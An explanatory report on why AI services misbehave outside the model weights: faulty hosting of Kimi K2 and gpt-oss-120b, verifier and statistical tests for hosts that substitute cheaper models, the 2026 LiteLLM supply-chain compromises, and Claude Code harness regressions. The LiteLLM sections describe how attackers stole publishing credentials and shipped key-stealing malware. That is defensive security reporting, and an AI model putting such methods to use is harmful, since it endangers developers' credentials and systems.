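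Moonshot also measures whether a host's model calls tools on the same requests as its own API. The measure, F1, is twice the number of requests on which both make a call, divided by the total number of calls from the two. vLLM scored 83.57%. The published percentages imply that both called a tool on 1,086 requests, vLLM alone on 239 and the official API alone on 188. When Moonshot ran its own API several times, its scores averaged only about 84%, so by this measure the repaired vLLM set-up was about as close to the official API as the API was to itself. The remaining gap was in the format of the calls.

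The first two faults came from a mismatch between two programs, and either organisation could have fixed its own side. Neither fault was in the model's parameters, which did not change. A host that downloaded the old template and never updated it would still have had both faults while selling the model under the same name as other hosts.

### A mathematics test on eleven hosts

In August 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis compared eleven hosts of gpt-oss-120b on the 30 questions of the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. It set the model's reasoning effort to "high" and ran the test 32 times on each host to limit the effect of chance.

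| Host | Median score, mid-August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, DeepInfra, Novita, Together AI | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% |
| Amazon | 83.3% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% |

Willison (2025) collected explanations for some of these scores in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*. A Microsoft engineer confirmed that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning setting, so customers who asked for high effort got medium. CompactifAI sells compressed models, which probably accounts for most of its low score. Amazon's result had no public explanation.

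The ranking was soon out of date. By 20 August, Azure and Groq had both reached 93.3%, Amazon was at 80.0%, and the chart now included Google's Vertex AI, at 83.3%.

A year later, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a broader comparison, the Endpoint Accuracy Index. An endpoint is one model served by one host. To get a reference score, the company runs the model's official parameters on its own machines, following the developer's instructions. It then reports each endpoint's accuracy as a percentage of that score. The index covers tool calling, hard academic questions and recall from long documents. *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists the software versions and settings used for each reference so that others can reproduce it.

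In the first results, the differences between hosts appeared to come from ordinary configuration choices. Some endpoints for GLM-5.2 capped answer length so tightly that they cut the model off before it finished reasoning, and the most restrictive scored half the reference score or less on the hard questions. On tool calling, some gpt-oss-120b endpoints scored 22% against the reference's 37%, which the company attributed to differences in how hosts format and parse calls. Most endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference, so large differences between hosts are not inevitable.

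Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covered 15 hosts in late 2026. Ten scored between 97% and 104% of the reference, and the lowest were Together AI at 81% and Google Vertex at 78%. Amazon had the highest score, after placing near the bottom in 2025. The tests had also changed, so the results don't prove that Amazon improved or that Together AI got worse, but a customer who had chosen a host from the 2025 chart had good reason to check again.

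### Precision and the choice of serving software

Reduced precision can make a host's answers worse, and people often suspect it first, but the number of bits alone is a poor guide to quality. According to the *Kimi K2.6* model card, Moonshot AI publishes the model's parameters in a 4-bit format, so a host running it at 4 bits is using the precision the developer chose. Hosts also decide how precisely to store the cached results from processing a prompt. In its *Kimi K2.6* guide, SGLang recommends an 8-bit cache by default for AMD chips, acknowledging that this saves memory but slightly reduces accuracy. Two hosts could therefore both follow official instructions and still run the model at different precisions.

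Serving programs also produce different results when precision is the same. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open-weight models on six serving programs with the same parameters, chip and settings. The largest gap was 16.6 percentage points, for a small reasoning model on school maths problems. A larger model, Qwen3 30B, varied by only about 0.1 points on the same problems. A customer therefore can't assume that a serving program that works well with one model will work well with another.

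### Moonshot's tests for hosts

Moonshot published its first tool, the K2 Vendor Verifier, in 2025 after complaints about tool calls on other companies' services. The results of 15 November 2025 for the version of Kimi K2 in the vLLM case show why it measured both F1 score and whether calls followed the schema. All of Groq's tool calls followed the schema, but its F1 score was 69.5%, well below the 80% that Moonshot considered acceptable. vLLM, SGLang and four commercial hosts had acceptable F1 scores, but only 72% to 76% of their calls followed the schema. The similar figures suggest a shared cause, quite possibly the lack of anything like the Enforcer, although Moonshot did not diagnose each host.

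Tool calls were only part of the problem. In Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which introduced the Kimi Vendor Verifier in 2026, the company reports that many odd benchmark scores for its K2 Thinking model came from wrong sampling settings. The new verifier has six checks:

| Check | Faults it can expose |
|---|---|
| Parameter check | Sampling settings that the host should have rejected |
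| OCRBench, reading text in images | Basic faults in image handling, in about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro, questions about images | Errors in preparing images for the model |
| AIME 2025, long mathematical answers | Cache bugs and losses of precision that short answers hide |
| Tool-call test | Calls on the wrong requests or in the wrong format |
| SWE-Bench, programming tasks | Failures over a complete agent task |

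A host must pass the parameter check before the other checks begin. According to EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, the tool sends requests with forbidden values for settings such as temperature and top-p, and the host passes if it refuses them and accepts the defaults. A host that accepts a forbidden temperature fails, even if its answers look fine.

A full run took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia H20 chips each, or 240 chip-hours. A host could reasonably do that before releasing a new model. The clothing retailer almost certainly would not, so it would have to rely on someone else's results. Moonshot promised a public leaderboard for this purpose. It also gives hosts early access to new models and works with the developers of vLLM and SGLang on the underlying faults, which probably helps more customers than a leaderboard would.

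Moonshot has a commercial interest in the ranking because it sells its own API. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* presents the test as a way to choose a host and promotes the official API in the same newsletter. The F1 score uses that API as its standard, so a host that called tools more sensibly than Moonshot would lose points. But Moonshot published the test code and half of the requests, and it gave several competitors perfect marks for format.

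Under Moonshot AI's 2026 licence for Kimi K3, a company that sells access to models and has over $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement before using K3 commercially. Earlier Kimi licences did not require this, according to the blog Interconnected. The licence exempts anyone who uses K3 through "certified inference partners", but does not explain how a host becomes certified. Moonshot now competes with these hosts, licenses them and grades them, so an independent reference like the one Artificial Analysis runs is useful even if Moonshot's tests are fair.

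### Testing whether two sets of answers come from the same model

Benchmarks catch differences that affect scores on their questions. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, took a more general approach, which compares the text itself and needs no correct answers. An auditor sends the same prompts to a host and to a trusted copy of the model, collecting about ten answers per prompt from each. The test then counts how often two answers to the same prompt have the same token in the same position. If k(x, y) is that count, the distance between the reference's answers x and the host's answers y is

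average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Suppose two answers from the reference match at an average of 12 of 50 positions, as do two answers from the host, but an answer from the host and one from the reference match at an average of only 9. The distance is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the host were running the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about equal and the distance would be close to zero.

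Random variation alone can produce a small distance. To find out how large a distance to expect by chance, the auditor can mix the two sets of answers, split them at random and recalculate the distance, repeating this many times. If very few random splits give a distance as large as the original one, the test flags the host.

In simulations with known changes, such as reduced precision or added watermarks, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4%. It was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit parameters. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, counting a match with either precision as a pass, and flagged 11. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and one was about as far from the real Llama 3 8B as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang co-founded Together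 AI and say he did this work in his Stanford role.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, that small changes to a model are hard to detect from its text. The classifiers they trained to tell a model's normal output from that of its 8-bit copies did no better than guessing. Asking a model what it was didn't help either, because it typically gave its family name and developer but not its size or precision. They also pointed out that a dishonest host could use the cheaper model for only some requests.

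*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of requests needed to catch a partial substitution. If a host sends a share ε of requests to a substitute, and the auditor recognises a substitute's answer with probability q, the chance of finding nothing in m requests is roughly e^(−εqm). To keep that chance below δ, the auditor needs

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

In one test, the substitute was a 4-bit copy of a small Qwen model, and the best type of prompt gave q = 0.42. If the host used the copy for a tenth of requests, the auditor would need about 72 requests for a 95% chance of detecting the substitution. With another type of prompt, q was 0.06, barely above the false-alarm rate of about 0.05, so more requests would hardly help.

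*KBF* (2026) uses questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, chosen because the real model answers them consistently and, where possible, a cheaper one answers differently. It needs only an API that the auditor trusts, so it can also check companies that resell closed models. Across 16 endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons. But with so few honest comparisons, a method with a true false-alarm rate of 17% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of raising none.

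### Honest hosts that fail

Honest hosts run the same model with different temperatures, system prompts and penalties for repeating words, and usually don't document these settings. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) tried to allow for this in *API-TAIL*. They score how surprising each answer would be if it came from the real model, then adjust the assumed temperature until the scores balance out across the whole batch. This removes most of the effect of a host's settings, because they shift all the answers together. If the host has substituted another model, some answers remain surprising after the adjustment, and the method counts those.

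Mei and colleagues set the number of surprising answers that triggers a flag by running the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. When they applied the same tolerant standard to two older tests on short answers, including the one from Gao and colleagues, neither could detect a host that substituted another model for 10% of 200 requests. The new method caught substitution at that rate at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one such case, with long answers, it almost never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests.

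It wrongly flagged 26 apparently honest endpoints in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. The researchers had classed these endpoints as honest based on their documentation and a short test of the temperature setting, so they couldn't rule out that some were substituting another model.

A failed test shows that a host's answers differ from the reference by more than the auditor chose to allow. When Mei and colleagues left repetition penalties out of their list of legitimate settings, their method flagged the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits on short answers. Another host openly added its own system prompt, and the method flagged it in 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on long ones. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also warns that a changed system prompt can look like a different model.

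A failed test also does not reveal the host's intentions. Azure's customers got less reasoning than they had asked for because of an outdated program, but a host trying to save money could have produced the same answers on purpose. Cai and colleagues add that a host may send requests to another model because the right one is overloaded. Customers should know about such a substitution, but it is different from a plan to overcharge them. The answers may also be no worse, since Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the distance their test measures and differences in accuracy on programming problems.

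Finding the cause of a failed test usually requires looking inside the host's software. The engineer who debugged Kimi K2 could build prompts by hand, read the model's raw output and inspect vLLM's code. A customer who buys the same model from a host can do none of this, so when a test fails, the customer has reason to question the host or switch to another but can't diagnose the problem.

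## A compromised connecting library: LiteLLM, March 2026

The LiteLLM incident was a deliberate attack, unlike the accidental faults in Claude's servers and Kimi K2's hosts. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to models. They did not touch any model, but had used a compromised security scanner to steal the credential that LiteLLM's developers used to publish new versions. The malicious versions stole passwords and keys from the people who installed them.

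### Why so many projects include LiteLLM

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that lets a program call more than 100 models through one interface. If the clothing retailer wanted to try another company's model, its engineers could change a setting and leave most of their code alone. Python programmers usually install LiteLLM from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts LiteLLM's normal volume at 15 to 20 million installations a week.

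Many developers install LiteLLM without choosing it, because agent frameworks such as CrewAI and DSPy depend on it and may install it automatically. FutureSearch, which discovered the attack, counted 2,337 PyPI packages that list LiteLLM as a direct dependency (*LiteLLM Hack*). Of these, 2,054 (88%) had version requirements that allowed the malicious releases. Most of them set only a minimum version, which any later release satisfies. The count leaves out packages that depend on LiteLLM only through another package.

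Library authors have a good reason to accept a wide range of LiteLLM versions, because a program normally can't use two libraries that require different exact versions. But accepting a wide range also lets a new release reach thousands of projects within minutes, before anyone has examined it.

LiteLLM also holds valuable secrets, because it needs an API key for each model company it calls. The security company Trend Micro points out that services like this keep API keys and cloud credentials in one place. That makes them valuable to an attacker with no special interest in AI, and Trend Micro sees this campaign as the work of such an attacker. A malicious package can also usually read whatever the person or program running it can read, so more than the model keys was at risk.

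### From a security scanner to two malicious releases

Trivy, an open-source program from Aqua Security, scans software for known weaknesses. LiteLLM's developers ran it in their automated build, which tests and publishes each new version. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), a reconstruction by the security company SOCRadar, starts in late February, when an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw stole a privileged access token from the Trivy project. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, and the intruder kept some access. On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP used that access to publish malicious versions of Trivy under the project's real name.

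LiteLLM's build did not specify a version of the scanner Trivy, so it ran a compromised one. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), names two other causes: all the steps in the build shared one environment, and the credentials for publishing releases were permanently available there. Trivy could therefore read those credentials, although it did not need them.

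Accounts differ on how the attackers' versions reached PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the attackers appear to have bypassed the build and uploaded them directly. SOCRadar also mentions an account in which the build published them. A direct upload seems more likely, because neither version had a matching release in LiteLLM's public code repository and the developers found no malicious change to the source code. A user who read that code before installing the package would have found nothing wrong.

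The credential was valid, so PyPI accepted the uploads, and users' computers then installed them because they came from PyPI under the right name. The malware searched for cryptocurrency wallets and for keys to cloud services, databases, code repositories and model companies' services. The first version ran only when a program loaded the affected part of LiteLLM, while the second required only that the package be installed.

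### The crash that exposed the attack

FutureSearch, whose product gives customers a team of AI researchers, used LiteLLM to choose among models from different companies. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) explains that the malicious version reached one of the company's engineers through another tool, the code editor Cursor, which had started a plugin that depended on LiteLLM and fetched its newest version.

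FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* shows that the plugin was the company's own. The plugin fetched the second malicious version six minutes after the upload. The engineer's project also used LiteLLM, but its settings ruled out recent versions, so it was safe. A mistake in the malware made it start copies of itself until about 11,000 processes overwhelmed the laptop, and the engineer forced a restart at 11:09 UTC.

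The engineer investigated with Claude Code, which first concluded that the processes were not malware and suggested that one of its own sessions had got stuck in a loop. After the engineer pressed it to keep looking, it identified the malicious package at 11:40. Within half an hour, the engineer had emailed PyPI and LiteLLM's developers and published a warning. Reopening Cursor then triggered the malicious package a second time.

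Trend Micro (2026) argues that without the crash, the malware could have gone unnoticed for much longer. Such attacks can also be found without a crash. Three days later, TeamPCP put malware into telnyx, a package for telephone services, and PyPI received the first report after an hour and 45 minutes. Researchers were probably watching for the group by then, so the telnyx case is weak evidence of how long LiteLLM's malware would have gone undetected if it had worked as intended.

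### Forty minutes or two and a half hours

LiteLLM said the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch later put the window at 46 minutes, from 10:39 to 11:25 UTC, and found 46,996 downloads in PyPI's public logs for that period. PyPI reported over 119,000 downloads in two hours and 32 minutes. An alert from NHS Digital, which runs technology for England's health service, gave a window of almost three hours.

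PyPI's figures are the most credible because PyPI carried out the quarantine and its timings fit FutureSearch's record. The engineer downloaded a fresh copy of the malicious package at 11:58, more than half an hour after the supposed quarantine at 11:25, and emailed PyPI in the same minute. PyPI says its first report came one hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which is also 11:58 if the count starts at 10:39. The 46,996 downloads therefore seem to cover only the first part of the window. A company that investigated only the first 46 minutes would have missed the period when about 60% of the downloads took place.

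Neither figure measures the number of victims. Automated build machines often start empty and download every package again for each job, so one company can account for hundreds of downloads. But an engineer who downloads a package once and builds it into a server image may spread it to many machines. PyPI compared its total with LiteLLM's normal traffic and estimated that 40% to 50% of installations fetched the newest version instead of a fixed one.

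### The list of 2,500 organisations

In August 2026, the security company CloudSEK obtained a dataset built from about 434,000 files the attackers had captured. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) reports that the data showed possible exposure at more than 2,500 organisations, but warns that this is not a count of victims. ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* repeats CloudSEK's warning that exposure does not prove a compromise, though its headline suggests otherwise.

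Most of this exposure began before 24 March, when the malicious LiteLLM versions did not yet exist. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 of the organisations and found that 2,085 of them, or 95%, first appeared before that date. Trivy is the likely source, because collection began 18 minutes after TeamPCP published the first malicious Trivy build. The other 103 organisations first appeared on 24 March, but some of them may have been running Trivy, and some of the 2,085 may have installed LiteLLM later, so LiteLLM's victims can't be counted from these dates.

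The records also vary in quality. SOCRadar rates 56% of the matches between files and organisations as high confidence, and even a high rating means only that a file probably came from that organisation's systems. Volkswagen is on the list with 2,242 build runs but no captured secrets. The evidence of harm is better for the European Commission. According to SOCRadar, the EU's cybersecurity service assessed with high confidence that attackers had entered one of the Commission's cloud accounts through the Trivy stage and taken about 92 gigabytes of compressed data.

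### Mercor and the four questions

Mercor, a start-up valued at $10 billion, recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to help produce training data for AI companies. About a week after the attack, it confirmed a security incident linked to LiteLLM. Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among its customers and reports that the breach may have exposed sensitive company and user data. In The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*, the company describes itself as one of thousands of affected firms.

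The size of the theft is less certain. The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have 4 terabytes of Mercor's data, according to SecurityWeek's *Mercor Hit by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. Fortune said reports that the data included customers' datasets and details of their secret projects were unconfirmed. TeamPCP had claimed responsibility for the LiteLLM attack, so the stolen credentials may have passed from one group to another. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a public incident database, says Meta stopped working with Mercor. If so, the attack disrupted an AI developer's work through a library that one of its suppliers used.

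Mercor and every other user of LiteLLM had to find out whether they had installed the package, which version they had, which machines it was on, and which keys those machines could access.

The first question is hard to answer because of transitive dependencies. The retailer's engineers could search their list of chosen packages, find no mention of LiteLLM and still have it installed through an agent framework. They would also have to check the tools on their laptops, because a plugin like FutureSearch's would not appear in the chatbot's list.

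A simple command shows which version of LiteLLM a machine has now, but not which version it had on 24 March. Many build machines exist only for a single job, so the evidence is in their logs. LiteLLM published scripts, written by volunteers, that search those logs for the two malicious versions. By default, the scripts covered jobs that started between 08:00 and 12:44 UTC. PyPI's figures imply that the malicious versions were available until about 13:11, so a company that changed the date in the scripts but not the hours could have missed almost half an hour of installations. LiteLLM also advised users in writing to check until 16:00, which was safer.

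The exposed keys matter most, because deleting the package does not cancel a key that someone has already copied. LiteLLM told users to treat every credential on an affected machine as stolen. On a build machine, that can include keys for publishing software, which an attacker could use to compromise another project. Replacing only some of the credentials is risky. Aqua did not replace all of its own, which let TeamPCP into Trivy three weeks later.

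### Which remedies would have stopped it

Fixing versions would have blocked the attack at two points. If LiteLLM's developers had fixed the version of Trivy in their build, the compromised scanner would not have run. A user's application that installed everything from an older lockfile would have kept its existing version of LiteLLM. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the program with its dependencies, was unaffected because its versions were fixed.

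PyPI recommends that a lockfile also record a hash for each package. A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone alters the file. Checking hashes would have made little difference for LiteLLM itself, because the attackers used new version numbers. But in the Trivy attack, TeamPCP redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of one component to malicious code, so a project that had locked itself to one of those labels without checking a hash would still have run the malware.

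A lockfile protects only the builds that use it. If the developers of an agent framework keep one, it protects their own tests, but people who install the framework still get whatever version of LiteLLM its published requirements allow. An engineer who updated the lockfile during the attack would have recorded the malicious file's hash as the correct one.

Delayed updates would have covered more cases. PyPI suggests setting installation tools to ignore releases less than, say, three days old. The malicious versions were gone within three hours, so this setting would have protected even the plugin on the FutureSearch laptop. The setting can also delay urgent security fixes, which PyPI advises letting through separately. The method depends on someone else finding the malware during the delay. If every user had waited three days, no laptop would have crashed on the first morning, and detection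 would have depended on the researchers who scan new packages.

Narrower credentials would have stopped the attack inside LiteLLM's build. After March, Dholakia and Jaff planned to run security scans separately from publishing, so that a compromised scanner could not read the release credentials. LiteLLM also adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which gives an approved build a short-lived credential for each release. If LiteLLM's users had given it narrower credentials, the malware would still have run but could have stolen less. Some risk would remain, because LiteLLM has to read the model keys to work.

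### The second compromise, in October

Another attack soon followed these repairs. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces it to 27 May, when a file in one of LiteLLM's public repositories exposed the master key to an experimental platform for running agents. LiteLLM quickly removed the file but never revoked the key. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation.

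The attacker now controlled the official release process. Normally, an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office had to approve each release, but the company had relaxed this rule that week to publish fixes faster. The attacker started the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. Wang notes that an owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

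On 21 October, LiteLLM's official release process published a malicious version to PyPI and, this time, to the Docker images as well. LiteLLM had begun signing its images after March so that users could confirm where they came from, but a valid signature would have offered no protection because the malicious release came from LiteLLM's release process. Short-lived publishing credentials didn't help either. FutureSearch may be right that Trusted Publishers would have prevented the March attack, but an attacker who controls the trusted process can also publish through it.

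Users could still have kept the malware out by using an older lockfile or by waiting three days to install new releases, since PyPI froze the release after about an hour and 45 minutes and LiteLLM removed the Docker images within another hour. Many users evidently did neither. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate of 49,000 downloads from the security company Wiz. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen Amazon credentials gave access to. No organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

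### What a bill of materials can and cannot show

A software bill of materials lists the components in a piece of software, including transitive dependencies if its maker has recorded them. Such a list would not have blocked either attack. The malicious package had the right name and came from the usual place, so it would have looked like any other entry until somebody reported it.

After that report, a company that kept a good component list for every build could have searched for the two version numbers and found the affected products in minutes. A similar question arose in May 2026, when attackers compromised the Python package of the model company Mistral AI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on that attack told users that LiteLLM did not include the package, because it calls Mistral's API directly. But a list for a finished product does not cover the plugins on an engineer's laptop or record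 which keys each machine could read. For those, a company needs an inventory of its machines and credentials.

An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets to the list. Such lists could have helped people find the models trained on LAION-5B, the image dataset that contained abuse material. People would learn much less from them about how a model behaves, because a model with a hidden behaviour planted during training would still have a correct name and hash.

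The list would also miss many faults in the layers around a model. The entry for Kimi K2 would be the same whether or not a host's chat template was faulty, and the entry for Claude Sonnet 4 would not have changed while Anthropic's servers were giving worse answers.

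## Three product changes that made Claude Code worse, March and April 2026

From early March 2026, programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become careless and forgetful. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes Anthropic had made to the harness. The servers that run the models, which had caused the trouble in 2025, were working normally. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork, but not developers who called the models through the API from their own software.

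| Change | In force (2026) | Models affected | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Shorter waits and fewer tokens |
| Removal of old reasoning from resumed sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Faster, cheaper resumption |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Shorter output |

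### What the harness does in a coding agent

Claude Code can read files, edit them and run commands on a programmer's computer. Its harness works much like the one in the retailer's chatbot, except that the tool calls act on the programmer's files. If an engineer at the clothing retailer asks Claude Code to fix a bug in the refund code, the model may call tools to read a file, edit it and then run the tests. After each call, the harness sends the model the whole conversation again, and one task can easily take dozens of these requests.

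The model keeps nothing between requests, so it has only what the harness sends it. This normally includes its own earlier reasoning, which records why it made each edit. The harness also sends an effort setting, which affects how much the model reasons before it acts. An engineer who sees a bad edit cannot easily tell whether the model made a mistake or the harness sent it the wrong material.

### A lower default for reasoning effort

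When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high. Some users found that the model occasionally reasoned for so long that the program looked frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks and avoided the very long waits. On 4 March, Anthropic made medium the default and explained the change in a dialog box.

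The software did what Anthropic intended, and the tests had predicted some loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much the loss would matter to users. An average can hide a large loss on a few tasks. If a tenth of tasks are hard, and the success rate on those falls from 60% to 40% while the rate on the others stays the same, the overall rate falls by only two percentage points. Someone who uses the agent mainly for hard tasks would see about 50% more failures.

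Anthropic added notices at startup and a more visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. They may have been content with it or never noticed the change. One user, replying to a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote that they had learned of the new default only when output quality "nosedived", and had lost perhaps a day's work. Anthropic restored high as the default on 7 April. It later gave Opus 4.7 a new default level, between high and the maximum.

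### A memory fault in resumed sessions

The second change involved the cached results of earlier requests. Anthropic's servers can reuse these results only if the next request begins with exactly the same text, and they delete them after a period of inactivity. If the engineer returned to a session after more than an hour, the servers would have to process the whole conversation again, so Anthropic decided to shorten it at that point by leaving out the older reasoning. The harness was supposed to do this once and then go back to sending the reasoning as usual.

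In the version that Anthropic shipped on 26 March, once a session had been idle for an hour, every later request included an instruction for the API to keep only the most recent block of reasoning. This continued until the user closed the program.

Suppose the engineer comes back from a long lunch and sends four messages, and the model produces one block of reasoning for each. The table shows which of these new blocks the model would have at the start of each turn.

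| Turn after the break | Intended design | Faulty version | New reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None yet | None yet | A |
| Second | A | A | B |
| Third | A and B | B | C |
| Fourth | A, B and C | C | D |

In block A, the model works out that the code must round each item's refund separately to match the customer's receipt, and edits the code accordingly. On the second turn, it writes tests. On the third, the engineer asks for a simpler function. The model still has the edited code but no longer has the reason for the edit, so it may well combine the rounding into one step and bring back the original fault. By the tenth turn, it would have one block of new reasoning instead of nine.

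The engineer could make this worse by sending a message while a tool was still running. The message started a new turn, so the harness dropped even the reasoning behind the job in progress. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed the fault on 10 April.

The fault also made subscribers reach their usage limits sooner. Removing a block of reasoning changes the text of the conversation, so the servers can't reuse the stored results for anything after that point. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a programmer's blog post, puts the cost of reading cached text at a tenth of the normal input price and the cost of storing it for five minutes at 1.25 times the normal price. At those rates, a 100,000-token conversation costs as much as 10,000 ordinary tokens if the servers can reuse all of it, and as much as 125,000 if they can reuse none. The increase would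 usually have been smaller, because the servers could still reuse the results for text before the missing block.

Anthropic believes these cache misses explain the separate complaints about limits, but they may explain only some of them. The same blog post describes how another user, Sean Swanson, analysed 119,866 requests and found that around 6 March Claude Code began storing most cached text for five minutes instead of an hour. An Anthropic engineer confirmed that this change was intentional. After the postmortem, the blogger dropped this explanation in favour of the memory fault. But Anthropic shipped that fault on 26 March, so it cannot have caused a change seen almost three weeks earlier, and both probably contributed to the complaints.

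### Why reviews, tests and staff use missed it

The faulty code passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and a period of use by Anthropic's own staff. It involved three parts of the stack: the harness's management of the conversation, the API and the model's reasoning. A reviewer could have found each part reasonable on its own. To see the fault, a tester would have had to leave a session idle for an hour, or simulate that, and then continue for at least three turns, because the model had everything it was meant to have in the first two.

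Two unrelated experiments made the fault harder to reproduce. One, which ran only inside Anthropic, changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the version that customers had. Finding and confirming the cause took over a week. Anthropic did not explain how either experiment affected the fault, and it gave no figure for the share of customers' sessions affected. That share could be quite small if the display change suppressed the fault in most of those sessions too.

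One of the automated reviewers was Anthropic's own. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), published 17 days before the fault shipped, describes a team of agents that already checked nearly every pull request (a proposed change to the code) at the company. The share of pull requests that received substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The last figure suggests that the reviewer seldom raised false alarms, but neither figure measures how many bugs it missed.

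User complaints were also hard to interpret. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the symptoms depended on when people used the program and which features they relied on. An engineer who had manually set the effort to high and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until 16 April. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its evaluations nor its own use of the program reproduced the problems.

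### An instruction to be brief

Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on 16 April, tends to write at length. This helps it with hard problems but uses more tokens. Anthropic adjusts its harness for each new model. For Opus 4.7, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss of quality. Anthropic wrote the line with Opus 4.7 in mind but also applied it to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

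During its investigation, Anthropic ran ablations, removing lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect. It also used a broader set of evaluations than before the release. On one of these, the new line lowered scores by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April.

Anthropic did not name the evaluation or give its size, so it is hard to judge how reliable the 3% figure is. If the evaluation had 1,000 questions and the normal score was 80%, a drop of three percentage points would be about 1.7 standard errors. A company that tests many lines on many evaluations should expect a few drops of that size by chance. Seeing the same drop on two models is stronger evidence, but both results came from one evaluation.

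Ablation can also miss harm that depends on several lines together, because removing one line at a time measures only its effect while all the others stay in place. Anthropic says the line did its damage in combination with other changes to the prompt. If two lines are both instructions to keep answers short, removing either may change nothing, even if the two together make the code worse. Testing every pair would catch this, but a prompt of 50 lines has 1,225 pairs.

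Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, to continue the ablations, and to release changes more gradually when they might reduce quality. It also said more of its staff would use the exact version customers have.

### What an outside analysis found

Users had been collecting their own evidence. In early April, a user posted a long complaint on Claude Code's GitHub page. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* links the user's account to Stella Laurenzo of the chip company AMD. The complaint was based on *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), an analysis of the programmer Ben Vanik's logs. Claude wrote the text. The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April, all from demanding work on compilers and drivers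 for graphics chips.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

According to the analysis, Anthropic had cut the model's reasoning and then hidden the cut. In early March, Claude Code stopped showing the reasoning, so Vanik's logs no longer contained it. But each block of reasoning still had a signature, a string of characters. In earlier logs, the signature's length had a correlation of 0.97 with the length of the reasoning. By late February, the typical block had shrunk by an estimated 67%, based on signature length.

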